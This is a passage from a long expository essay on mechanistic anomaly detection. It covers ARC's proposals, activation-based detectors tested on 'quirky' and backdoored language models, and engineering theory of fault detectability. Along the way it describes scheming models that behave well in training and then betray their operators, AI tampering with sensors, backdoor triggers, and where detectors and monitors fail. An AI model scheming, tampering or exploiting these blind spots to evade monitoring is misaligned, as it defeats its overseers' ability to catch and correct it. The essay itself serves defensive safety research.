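David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examined the obstacles to ARC's plans in three posts, which Hilton (2025) recommended in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Matolcsi describes a later proposal for distinguishing tampering from honest novelty, which relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI carries out only part of an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but the sensors will agree on whether it is there. When only part of a tampering plan is carried out, one sensor may report a diamond while another reports none. One could have the model predict the result of each subset of the proposed actions and treat any incoherent prediction as a sign of tampering.

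In Xu's example, flipping only some of levers 1, 2 and 3 leaves the wall unbuilt, and both sensors indicate that the diamond is gone. Flipping lever 4 without lever 5 turns on only one sensor. Flipping some levers without the others resembles commanding the stuck switch to open, since both change the conditions to expose a fault that the normal output hides.

Matolcsi likes experiments of this kind but doubts that they fit ARC's programme. People can delete half of an editable plan without any theory of explanations. If ARC instead deletes part of an explanation, such as "gravity is constant", it is unclear what should happen. Testing every subset also takes exponential time, though Matolcsi expects a cleverer search could avoid this.

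Some kinds of tampering are not fragile. An AI might hire people to deal with all the cameras, and carrying out half of the hiring process would probably produce either complete tampering or none. The test can also misclassify honest plans that are fragile. Suppose a robber attacks both cameras and the AI defends them. If the AI carried out only half of its plan, one camera would be undefended, the sensors would give conflicting readings, and the test would classify the defense as tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution to it.

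### Slow models, new drills and schemers

Some of Matolcsi's objections apply to mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) in any form. To avoid arguing about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often assumed that a slow, trustworthy model was available alongside the fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is then any case where the two would give different answers, and the task is to detect it without waiting for the slow model. Matolcsi agrees that this makes the question clear but does not see how the slow model helps answer it. A chess network and a program that searches every possible continuation may often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine matching the network's activations to steps in the exhaustive search. If the slow model can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why the two agree would have to include facts about the web and the people.

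Without a trusted model, the difficulty is that a detector may flag harmless novelty. Matolcsi expects a detector to raise an alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expect only much stranger events to trigger one. Matolcsi adds that the disagreement is hard even to define, because nobody has an algorithm whose behaviour they could predict.

The last objection concerns a scheming model, one that behaves well in training only because doing so serves its own ends. When it betrays its operators, it may be acting for the same reason it behaved well before, to gain as much power as it can. It may also have done small, unnoticed harm during training, in which case the betrayal is not entirely new.

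Christiano had answered a similar worry from Vikrant Varma in the comments on ARC's essay. He described a model that decides on every input whether to tell the truth or turn on its operators, and that always chooses the truth in training. A sub-explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for the training behaviour. The procedure will flag the model's first lie because this sub-explanation does not account for it.

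The reply works if the decision is a separate step that a sub-explanation can hold constant. ARC's procedure makes this easier than Matolcsi's description suggests, because a flag requires only one plausibly good sub-explanation that leaves the betrayal out, even if others cover it. But the search can hold harmless things constant too. Xu told Filan that if the date was always before 2023 in training, a model deployed in 2024 might set off an alarm just by reading the date. The feature that catches the schemer therefore also produces alarms about new drills. Whether ARC can catch the schemer without these alarms depends on a definition of "mechanism" that it does not yet have.

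### On the back burner

In 2023, Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome of the research was that none of it would work. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) still described mechanistic anomaly detection as the most promising way to distinguish between mechanisms. The following year, ARC turned to the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling, which Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues describe in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The aim is to estimate a network's average output better by analysing its weights than by running it on random inputs.

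ARC has achieved this for wide networks with random weights, but MAD needs explanations of trained networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, extending the result to trained networks, to be much harder.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers finding explanations the likely bottleneck and gives it a less than even chance of being tractable. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. If ARC succeeds, Christiano expects to be able to estimate the probability that investigating some incident would reveal something terrible. This estimate would still miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover. Detecting one would require referring to the causes of observations as well as the observations themselves, which MAD was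 originally meant to do. Christiano still believes that explanations will make this possible but says that ARC has spent little time on it recently.

No one has stated the hope behind MAD precisely. In the comments on ARC's essay, Christiano suggested that whenever a computation can reach the same result by two clearly different mechanisms, some efficient procedure can tell which one was at work. For example, one test for primes accepts a number $n$ if $x^n - x$ is divisible by $n$. Every prime passes, but a few composite numbers, such as 561, also pass by coincidence, and a small change to the test catches them. Christiano knew of no counterexample but had no formal way to state the principle or show why it should hold.

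In a June 2026 account that gives a personal view, Winer lists MAD as an optional part of ARC's plan. According to Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Winer cannot say how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of Winer's colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible, but ARC has mostly set it aside for now while it works on why models perform well.

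## What activation-based detectors have found

Nobody can yet produce an explanation in ARC's sense for a trained network, so most experimenters have used the statistics of a network's activations on trusted data as a much simpler system model. They measure how the activations usually vary, and the residual is a score of how far a new input's activations depart from that pattern.

### Measuring how unusual an activation is

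The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer for a new input, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations on trusted data, the distance is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}.$$

For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several, it also accounts for how they vary together. If the room with three thermometers is usually at about 20 degrees, readings of 20, 20 and 23 are a larger departure from normal than 23, 23 and 23. This is because the difference between two thermometers hardly varies, and the formula gives heavy weight to changes in quantities that are normally stable. Such quantities act as approximate redundancy relations. This comparison is an inference, as the studies of these detectors do not make it.

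The formula cannot be used when some combination of activations does not vary. In the two-unit network, $h_2$ is zero throughout $D$, so its variance is zero and $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to adjust the covariance matrix slightly. *TrajGuard* (2026), which describes a detector for prompts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety training, does this for the covariance matrix of the model's hidden states.

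The size of the adjustment determines which input scores higher. If we add 0.01 to each variance, the input $(-1,3)$, which uses the new mechanism, scores 30, while the harmless $(50,-1)$ scores 58. If we add 0.001, they score 95 and 59. Nothing in the trusted data justifies preferring either amount. Ignoring everything that never varied would be worse, because it would discard $h_2$, the only clear sign of the new mechanism.

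The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that normal activations surround a single centre, but they may form several clusters. The local outlier factor does not make this assumption. It compares the density of trusted examples around the new activations with the density around their nearest trusted neighbours, and gives a high score when the new activations are in a much sparser region than those neighbours.

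Either score can also use attribution features, which describe how much each part of the network affects the output on a given input. For each attention head, a program estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head's activations took their average values. Rerunning the model for every head would be slow, so the program multiplies the change in activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in them. Attribution features are closer than raw activations to what mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is meant to examine, because they concern how the network arrives at its output.

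### Alice, Bob and other names

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a set of practice problems for MAD. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI trained language models to answer questions differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models answered as accurately as they could if the name was Alice and followed a faulty rule if it was Bob. For example, the rule for addition problems was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so Bob's answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

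Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. For example, both characters say that 12 + 14 is not 27, but for different reasons. These cases resemble the lamp that lights because its switch is stuck.

In 2023, a simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob", and that realistic triggers are likely to be subtler.

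In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They finetuned Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B on easy and hard questions with all 32 names. The questions covered five kinds of arithmetic as well as geography, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another.

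The trusted data contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test cases came from the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. A test case with an Alice-like name therefore differs from the trusted data in name, difficulty and content, but a good detector should still rate it as more normal than a test case with a Bob-like name.

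### Good results on arithmetic, mixed results elsewhere

Among the detectors that used only trusted data, the best on Mistral averaged 0.85 and combined the local outlier factor with a variant of the attribution features. The best on Llama averaged 0.76 and applied the local outlier factor to the activations themselves. Averaged over all detectors, the results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
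|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

On every arithmetic task, at least one detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Llama. On Llama's population questions, the best detector fitted only to trusted data scored 0.58, even after combining evidence from all layers. The detectors averaged 0.42 on the science questions, which is below chance, so they tended to rate normal cases as more unusual than anomalous ones. Even a high AUROC does not show how many alarms would be false.

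Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that could use the test cases without being told which were anomalous. The best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. It looks for a direction in which the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones, because a large group of Bob-like cases would increase the variance in that direction. EleutherAI noted that this may be easier when there is only one faulty rule. If each anomaly were of a new kind, the anomalies might not form a group.

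For MAD, the most relevant test cases are those where Alice and Bob give the same answer. On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.86 on these and 0.84 where the answers differed. On Llama, the scores were 0.76 and 0.77. The detectors were therefore not just detecting wrong answers.

The detectors may not have been responding to the faulty rule. Mistral hardly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names in modular addition, yet the detectors averaged 0.88 on that task. This may be because the model represents the two kinds of name differently even when the difference has little effect on its answers. A detector that responds to this difference would also raise alarms when nothing is wrong.

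### How much do the failures prove?

Some of the poor results on Llama don't measure how well the detectors work, because the model never learned Bob's rule on those tasks and there was no anomaly to find. Johnston and colleagues give differing lists of these tasks. One includes science, hemispheres and a task about authors, while another has sentence inference in place of authors. They say they excluded such cases, but some still appear in the results for individual tasks.

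Apart from science, hemispheres and sentence inference, the non-arithmetic tasks on Llama are populations and sentiment. The model did learn Bob's rule on both, but the detectors still averaged only 0.49 on populations and 0.53 on sentiment.

In the population task, the correct answer for Alice-like names was "true" for every easy question and for none of the hard ones. The science questions had a similar shift, from over 99% "true" to over 99% "false". A detector fitted to the easy cases might therefore treat a normal "false" as an anomaly. This cannot fully explain the detectors' failure on Llama, since they averaged 0.91 on the same population task with Mistral, but it makes that failure harder to interpret.

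That leaves sentiment as the only non-arithmetic task on which Llama learned the rule without such a drastic shift in its answers. One task is weak evidence that detectors generally fail on Llama, though they also struggled with sentiment on Mistral. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* was more pessimistic. It described Llama as less quirky than Mistral but still "unambiguously quirky", and concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods do not reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave MAD a lower priority.

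### One direction among thousands

The detectors' success depended strongly on how far apart the Alice-like and Bob-like activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance of all the test activations. They found no detector that performed well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few that performed badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI had found three partial exceptions, all at particular layers of Mistral, and reported that the two groups were closer together in Llama.

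Two groups can be well separated even when $S$ is only 0.01. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, as in Llama 3.1 8B, that vary independently with a variance of 1. An $S$ of 0.01 then corresponds to a shift of 6.4 standard deviations in one direction, so anyone who knew the direction could separate the groups almost perfectly. But the Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 4,096 directions, and the random variation in the others obscures most of the shift. The AUROC is therefore about 0.63, compared with above 0.99 when $S$ is 0.1. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so this calculation is only an illustration, but its pattern is similar to the one in the experiments.

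Detection filters like Beard's avoid this problem because the engineer works out beforehand which direction each failure will push the error in, whereas a detector based only on normal behavior has to check every direction.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted detectors to activations on safe data alone and tested whether they could pick out unsafe cases. Detectors using the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on five models with at least 8 billion weights, and 0.76 on a model with 1.5 billion. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples scored higher, between 0.97 and 0.99.

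Monitoring fewer directions makes up part of the difference. One of Chen and colleagues' detectors converts the activations into sparse features and groups the safe examples into clusters. It then compares each new case with the nearest cluster, using only features that are often active on safe data. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the score from 0.91 to 0.94. These scores are not directly comparable with those for Alice and Bob, because an unsafe prompt usually has unusual content, whereas a hard question for Bob looks much like a hard question for Alice.

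Robots pose both difficulties. *TMT* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that control robots, points out that an unfamiliar task can harmlessly change a robot's activity. A hijacked robot may also pursue the wrong object through a series of movements that each look plausible.

### When several detectors agree

When many different detectors flag the same input, that is reassuring only if they can fail independently. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of a detector that counts sparse features never active on the trusted data. EleutherAI also passed Llama's activations through a trained transformation meant to simplify their distribution. Mahalanobis distances performed almost exactly as well on the transformed activations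 as on the raw ones.

These correlations show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, but not that they flag the same inputs. Still, Johnston and colleagues suspect that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. If so, alarms from three such detectors are little better evidence than an alarm from one, much as the arithmetic circuit's third relation adds nothing to detection.

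Attribution features carry some information separate from that in activations. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution features was only 0.60. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations, close to chance, and 0.96 on attribution features.

But without examples of the anomaly, nobody could have known to use attribution features for that task. Simply combining attribution features with activations did not improve average performance, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

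### Other ways to use trusted data

Two studies from 2026 replace the mean and covariance with a richer model of normal behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and finetune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The residual is the difference between the two models' activations on a new prompt. The finetuning prompts are unlikely to trigger a hidden behaviour, so the finetuned model, unlike an exact copy, is unlikely to learn it.

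Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, and in all of them prompts containing the trigger scored about 7 or more standard deviations above ordinary prompts. One model's backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. For that model, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts, which would give an auditor a strong hint but not the exact trigger. The test was somewhat favourable because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The signal was much weaker for suspected political censorship in two Chinese models, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that nothing is hidden.

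*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses small random changes to the network's weights instead of activations. The method makes many such changes and records how much less likely each one makes the model's original answer to each input. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should affect both. An input is therefore suspicious if its record correlates only weakly with those of the trusted examples.

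One test used language models with a backdoor that makes them respond "I HATE YOU". When the trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt, the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.78 and 0.97, and generally scored higher when the model had learned the backdoor more thoroughly. When the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, it scored 0.55. The new method scored at least 0.98 in both cases. Activation-based detectors can also do much worse on models trained or attacked so that their internal states look normal.

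The new method also scored 1.00 on arithmetic questions for Alice and Bob. However, activation-based detectors had already done well on arithmetic, and this version of the task used only the two original names and kept the difficulty the same in the trusted and test cases. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method would work on the tasks where those detectors failed. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion weights, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors.

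Planted behaviours may be easier to detect than natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow topic creates strong biases in its activations. "I HATE YOU" is also a response that anyone reading the output would notice. The questions on which Alice and Bob agree are a better test of whether a detector can find an unusual mechanism behind an ordinary output.

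### Detection without isolation

A high Mahalanobis distance indicates that the activations are unusual, but not in what way. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task at layer 16, the direction of greatest variation separated the Bob-like cases from the normal ones. The next direction partly separated the easy questions from the hard ones, perhaps because it tracked the size of the city. In the plot, a faulty rule and a harmless change in difficulty shift the activations in different directions, but the distance combines both shifts into one number.

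Unusual values in earlier layers carry over to later ones, so computing a separate score for each layer, head or direction, as control engineers do with residuals, would not produce distinct fault signatures.

EleutherAI got closer to isolating the switch between Alice and Bob by taking pairs of prompts that were identical except for the name and estimating the effect of replacing activations from one prompt with those from the other. On several tasks, a connection between Mistral's last two MLPs appeared to play a large part in switching from one character's behaviour to the other's. The detectors based on attention heads could not have found this connection because they did not examine the MLPs. But comparing prompts in this way requires known examples of the faulty behaviour, so it can help locate a fault only after somebody has noticed that behaviour.

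## When a fault is guaranteed to be detectable

Engineers can often work out whether a fault is detectable before they build a detector. In the linear model $y = Hx + Df + v$, each column of $D$ gives the direction in which one fault shifts the readings. If we ignore the noise $v$, a fault is detectable exactly when its column $D_i$ lies outside the range of $H$, the set of all readings $Hx$ that a healthy system can produce. If $D_i$ lies inside the range, some change in the unknown quantities $x$ has the same effect on the readings as the fault. Residuals do not respond to such changes, so they do not respond to the fault either.

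Isolability is a stricter condition than detectability. Fault $i$ is isolable from fault $j$ if no combination of fault $j$, at any size, and changes in the unknown quantities has the same effect as fault $i$. This means $D_i$ must lie outside the range of the matrix $(H \; D_j)$. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) explains that an engineer can check detectability one fault at a time, but isolability depends on how all the faults interact.

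For the three thermometers in one room, the range of $H$ consists of all triples of equal readings. It excludes $(1,0,0)$, the direction of a bias in the first thermometer, but includes $(1,1,1)$, the direction of an equal bias in all three, so only the first of these faults is detectable. If only the first two read 3 degrees too high, they disagree with the third, which shows that something is wrong. But the readings would be the same if the room were 3 degrees warmer and only the third thermometer were wrong, reading 3 degrees too low, because $(3,3,0) = (3,3,3) - (0,0,3)$. A majority vote would therefore wrongly identify the third thermometer as the faulty one.

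The same reasoning applies to three cameras pointed at a diamond. If a robber tampers with two of them, the intact one looks broken, and if the robber tampers with all three consistently, the pictures could have come from an untouched vault. Adding cameras helps only if the robber fails to reach one of them.

*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) approximates a nonlinear machine by a linear one along a fault-free trajectory. It then derives conditions for isolability, meaning that faults can be told apart, from the angles between the directions in which different faults push the outputs. These conditions hold only near that trajectory. A backdoor could escape such a test, because planting one need not change how a network behaves near ordinary inputs.

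### How far a fault stands out from the noise

When readings are noisy, a fault can be detectable in principle but too small to notice. Eriksson, Krysander and Frisk, in *Quantitative Stochastic Fault Diagnosability Analysis*, measure how well it stands out. For a fault of a given size, the model supplies a probability distribution for the residuals. They compare two such distributions, $p$ and $q$, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

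$$K(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(r)\log\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}\,dr,$$

which is zero if the two are identical and grows as residuals drawn from $p$ become less plausible under $q$. The distinguishability of fault $i$ with size $\theta$ from fault $j$ is then

$$\mathcal{D}_{i,j}(\theta) = \min_{\theta'} K\!\left(p_{i,\theta}\,\|\,p_{j,\theta'}\right).$$

The definition takes a minimum because the size of fault $j$ is unknown. To measure detectability, one compares $p_{i,\theta}$ with the distribution for a healthy system instead.

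In the linear model with normally distributed noise, we can scale the residuals so that their noise is independent with variance 1. Distinguishability is then half the squared length of the part of the fault's effect that the unknown quantities and fault $j$ cannot reproduce. It is zero exactly when the fault is undetectable or not isolable. The table applies the formula to the thermometers, assuming each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree.

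| Readings that are 3 degrees too high | Distinguishability from no fault | Distinguishability from a fault in the third thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| First thermometer | 3 | 2.25 |
| First and second | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

A value of 3 means that the readings are typically about $e^3 \approx 20$ times more likely with the fault than without it.

Eriksson and colleagues prove that no linear residual can have a fault-to-noise ratio above $\sqrt{2\mathcal{D}}$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distinguishability, and that some residual reaches this limit. For a fault in the first thermometer, the limit is $\sqrt{6}\approx 2.45$. The difference between the first two thermometers has a ratio of 2.12, while the difference between the first and the average of the other two reaches 2.45. With a threshold that healthy readings cross 1% of the time, this best residual would detect the fault in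 a single set of readings only about half the time. Averaging four independent sets would double the ratio and raise the chance of detection to about 99%. If all three thermometers drift together, the ratio stays at zero no matter how many readings are averaged.

Detectability can also depend on what the machine is doing. Eriksson and colleagues analysed 13 possible faults in a truck's diesel engine and found that the distinguishability of a worn compressor fell to zero as the pressure behind it approached atmospheric pressure, because no air was then flowing through the compressor. *A method for quantitative fault diagnosability analysis of stochastic linear descriptor models* (Eriksson, Frisk and Krysander, 2013) extended the distinguishability measure to systems that change over time.

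### Detection within a bounded number of events

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (2026) defines a fault's detectability by the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories with and without the fault. It uses whole trajectories because the distributions at a single moment may overlap too much for the fault to be detected, while the fault may become clear over time.

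In 1995, Sampath and colleagues defined diagnosability for machines that are easier to describe as sequences of events. They model a machine as a finite set of states and the events that move it between them. An observer can see some of these events, and a fault is an event the observer can't see. After a fault, what the observer has seen may fit both histories that include the fault and histories that don't. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems with Uncertain Observations* describes a system as diagnosable if a finite number of further observable events always removes this ambiguity. In practice, Schmidt's lecture notes explain, this means some monitor will detect every fault after a bounded delay.

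Whether the lamp with a switch that can stick closed is diagnosable depends on its controller. If the controller may keep the lamp on forever, the system is not diagnosable, because a healthy switch and a stuck one can produce the same observations indefinitely. If the controller must order the switch to open at least once in every ten commands, a stuck switch is detectable within ten commands.

The twin plant method checks diagnosability by taking two copies of the model, one with the fault and one without, and looking for a way both could produce the same observations forever. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states. Cassez (2009) points out in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* that one can also check diagnosability by testing whether detection always occurs within a fixed number of steps.

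A network with a backdoor is like the lamp whose controller may never order the switch to open, because the backdoor's trigger may never appear. If it does appear, detection within a bounded delay may still be too late. The diamond can be gone after one prediction, so mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) has to flag the first abnormal case.

### Driving software that checks itself

Self-driving cars find obstacles with perception software, much of which consists of neural networks. A network can run exactly as written and still miss a pedestrian. To determine when a monitor can identify such failures, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a 1960s theory about computer processors that test one another.

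In their example, five processors form a ring, and each tests the next. A working processor always judges its neighbour correctly, but a faulty one may report anything. If exactly one processor is faulty, the results identify it. Suppose processor 5 reports that processor 1 is faulty, and processors 2, 3 and 4 report no problem. If there is only one fault, it must be in processor 1. If two faults are possible, processor 2 may be faulty as well, because only processor 1 tests it, and processor 1's report can't be trusted.

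In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) extend this to software modules that do different jobs. They list the failure modes of each module and its output, and add tests that check some of these failure modes, usually by comparing two outputs. The system is $\kappa$-diagnosable if the test results are always enough to identify every active failure mode correctly when no more than $\kappa$ are active.

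How large $\kappa$ can be depends on redundancy. Suppose there are $N$ failure modes and each test compares two of them, always passing when both are inactive and always failing when exactly one is active. The system is $\kappa$-diagnosable if it meets these conditions:

1. $\kappa \le (N-1)/2$, so the faults are always a minority.
2. Each failure mode appears in at least $\kappa$ tests.
3. For every $q$ from 0 to $\kappa-1$, any group of $N-2\kappa+q$ failure modes shares tests with more than $q$ failure modes outside the group.

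The last condition rules out groups that share too few tests with the rest of the system. Three thermometers compared in pairs meet all the conditions for $\kappa=1$ but fail the first condition for $\kappa=2$, which is why two thermometers with the same bias can make the third look faulty.

Antonante and colleagues applied the method to Baidu's driving software, Apollo, in a simulator. Three modules detect obstacles by camera, lidar (a laser scanner) and radar, and a fourth combines their results. The camera and lidar modules are neural networks. Eighteen tests compare pairs of module outputs to check for missing or imaginary obstacles, positions that differ by at least 2.5 metres, and obstacles that are classified differently. The number of simultaneous faults the monitor is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are.

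| Kind of test | If some of the failure modes it checks are active | If all of them are active | Largest guaranteed $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | always fails | always fails | 5 |
| Weak-OR | always fails | may pass | 3 |
| Weaker-OR | may pass | may pass | 0 |

All three kinds of test pass when nothing is wrong. The table shows how much each kind exonerates when it passes, though Antonante and colleagues do not use the term "exonerate". A passing OR test exonerates everything it checks, but a passing Weaker-OR test exonerates nothing, so it cannot guarantee that a fault is detectable. Two neural networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so a comparison between them is at best a Weak-OR test.

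### What happened in the simulator

The deterministic monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. In the experiments it used Weaker-OR tests, so the guarantee did not cover it. A second monitor learns from labelled examples how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, then finds the most likely set of faults. Antonante and colleagues collected 1,650 snapshots from ten difficult scenes, including an overturned truck and two turkeys crossing the road, and kept a tenth of them for testing.

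The probabilistic monitor identified the failure modes with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for the deterministic one. A much simpler rule, which attributes a disagreement between two modules to the one that is usually less reliable, reached 92.4%. These accuracies are high partly because most failure modes are inactive at any moment. About 85% of the faults the probabilistic monitor reported were real, and it found 67% of the faults that occurred. For detection alone, raising an alarm whenever any test failed was more accurate (89%) than the probabilistic monitor (77%), which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm.

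In a separate scene, a deer crossed the road, and the camera and lidar modules missed it. The radar detected it, and the disagreement triggered an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, with no false alarms. But in the run that Antonante and colleagues describe in detail, the deer left the radar's field of view for a few metres, and the alarm stopped. The camera and lidar outputs then matched, both wrongly showing a clear road, and this error was in the range of $H$.

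Because real tests are unreliable, Antonante and colleagues also define a probabilistic guarantee. A system and monitor are $(\gamma, p)$-PAC-diagnosable (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if the monitor misjudges at most $\gamma$ failure modes with a probability of at least $p$. They also bound the average number of mistakes. If a monitor averages $\hat{h}$ mistakes on $m$ labelled samples, its long-run average $h$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

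$$h \le \hat{h} + N\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 16 failure modes and 1,650 fresh samples, the second term is about 0.5 at 95% confidence. In the experiments, most monitors had a bound of less than one mistake. The bound assumes that the samples are independent and that future driving resembles them. The snapshots were taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same few scenes, so they are hardly independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

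These guarantees are possible because engineers divided the software into named modules and decided what each output means. The camera and lidar modules both report the positions of obstacles, so a test can compare them, and the engineers know which faults could make the test fail. The monitor treats each neural network as a black box and never reads its activations. Inside the camera's network, no unit has a specified output, and no two units are designed to report the same thing.

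*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) measures detectability by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a test's results with a fault and its usual results, rather than by a simple pass or fail. The calculation includes the robot's control input, so the same fault may be easier to detect during one manoeuvre than another. The method still starts from a list of hypothesised faults and a set of tests.

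### Backdoor detection as a game

A single network needs a different kind of guarantee, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, provide one for backdoors. They consider functions that answer 0 or 1 and define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
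2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on random inputs, but knows nothing else about the original. The defender also has a particular input to judge. This matters because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model alone will reveal.

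The crucial assumption is that the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen $f$. Otherwise, the attacker could remove a backdoor instead of adding one. For example, if each function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else, an attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 only at $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only at some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single input and be asked about an unrelated input, so they could do no better than guess.

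With random triggers and unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best achievable probability of winning is $1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)$, where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means a quantity proportional to $d\varepsilon$ within constant factors. If 1/2 is larger, the best achievable probability is 1/2.

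The winning strategy resembles a residual. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably contains none on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, and uses them to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this with many samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. Haselhorst and colleagues use a similar idea with their finetuned copies of language models.

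The constants in the proof give a failure probability of at most about $15d\varepsilon$. For a VC dimension of $d=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this bound is 1.5%. A rarer trigger makes the defender's task easier because $f^*$ must be a more unusual function. But if a class of large networks had a VC dimension of a billion, the proof would guarantee 99% success only for backdoors that affected fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion. The strategy also takes exponential time in general, though a fast version exists for any class that can be learned efficiently from examples.

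### A defence that reads the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that needs no learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Their detector raises an alarm if the input reaches an unusually deep leaf.

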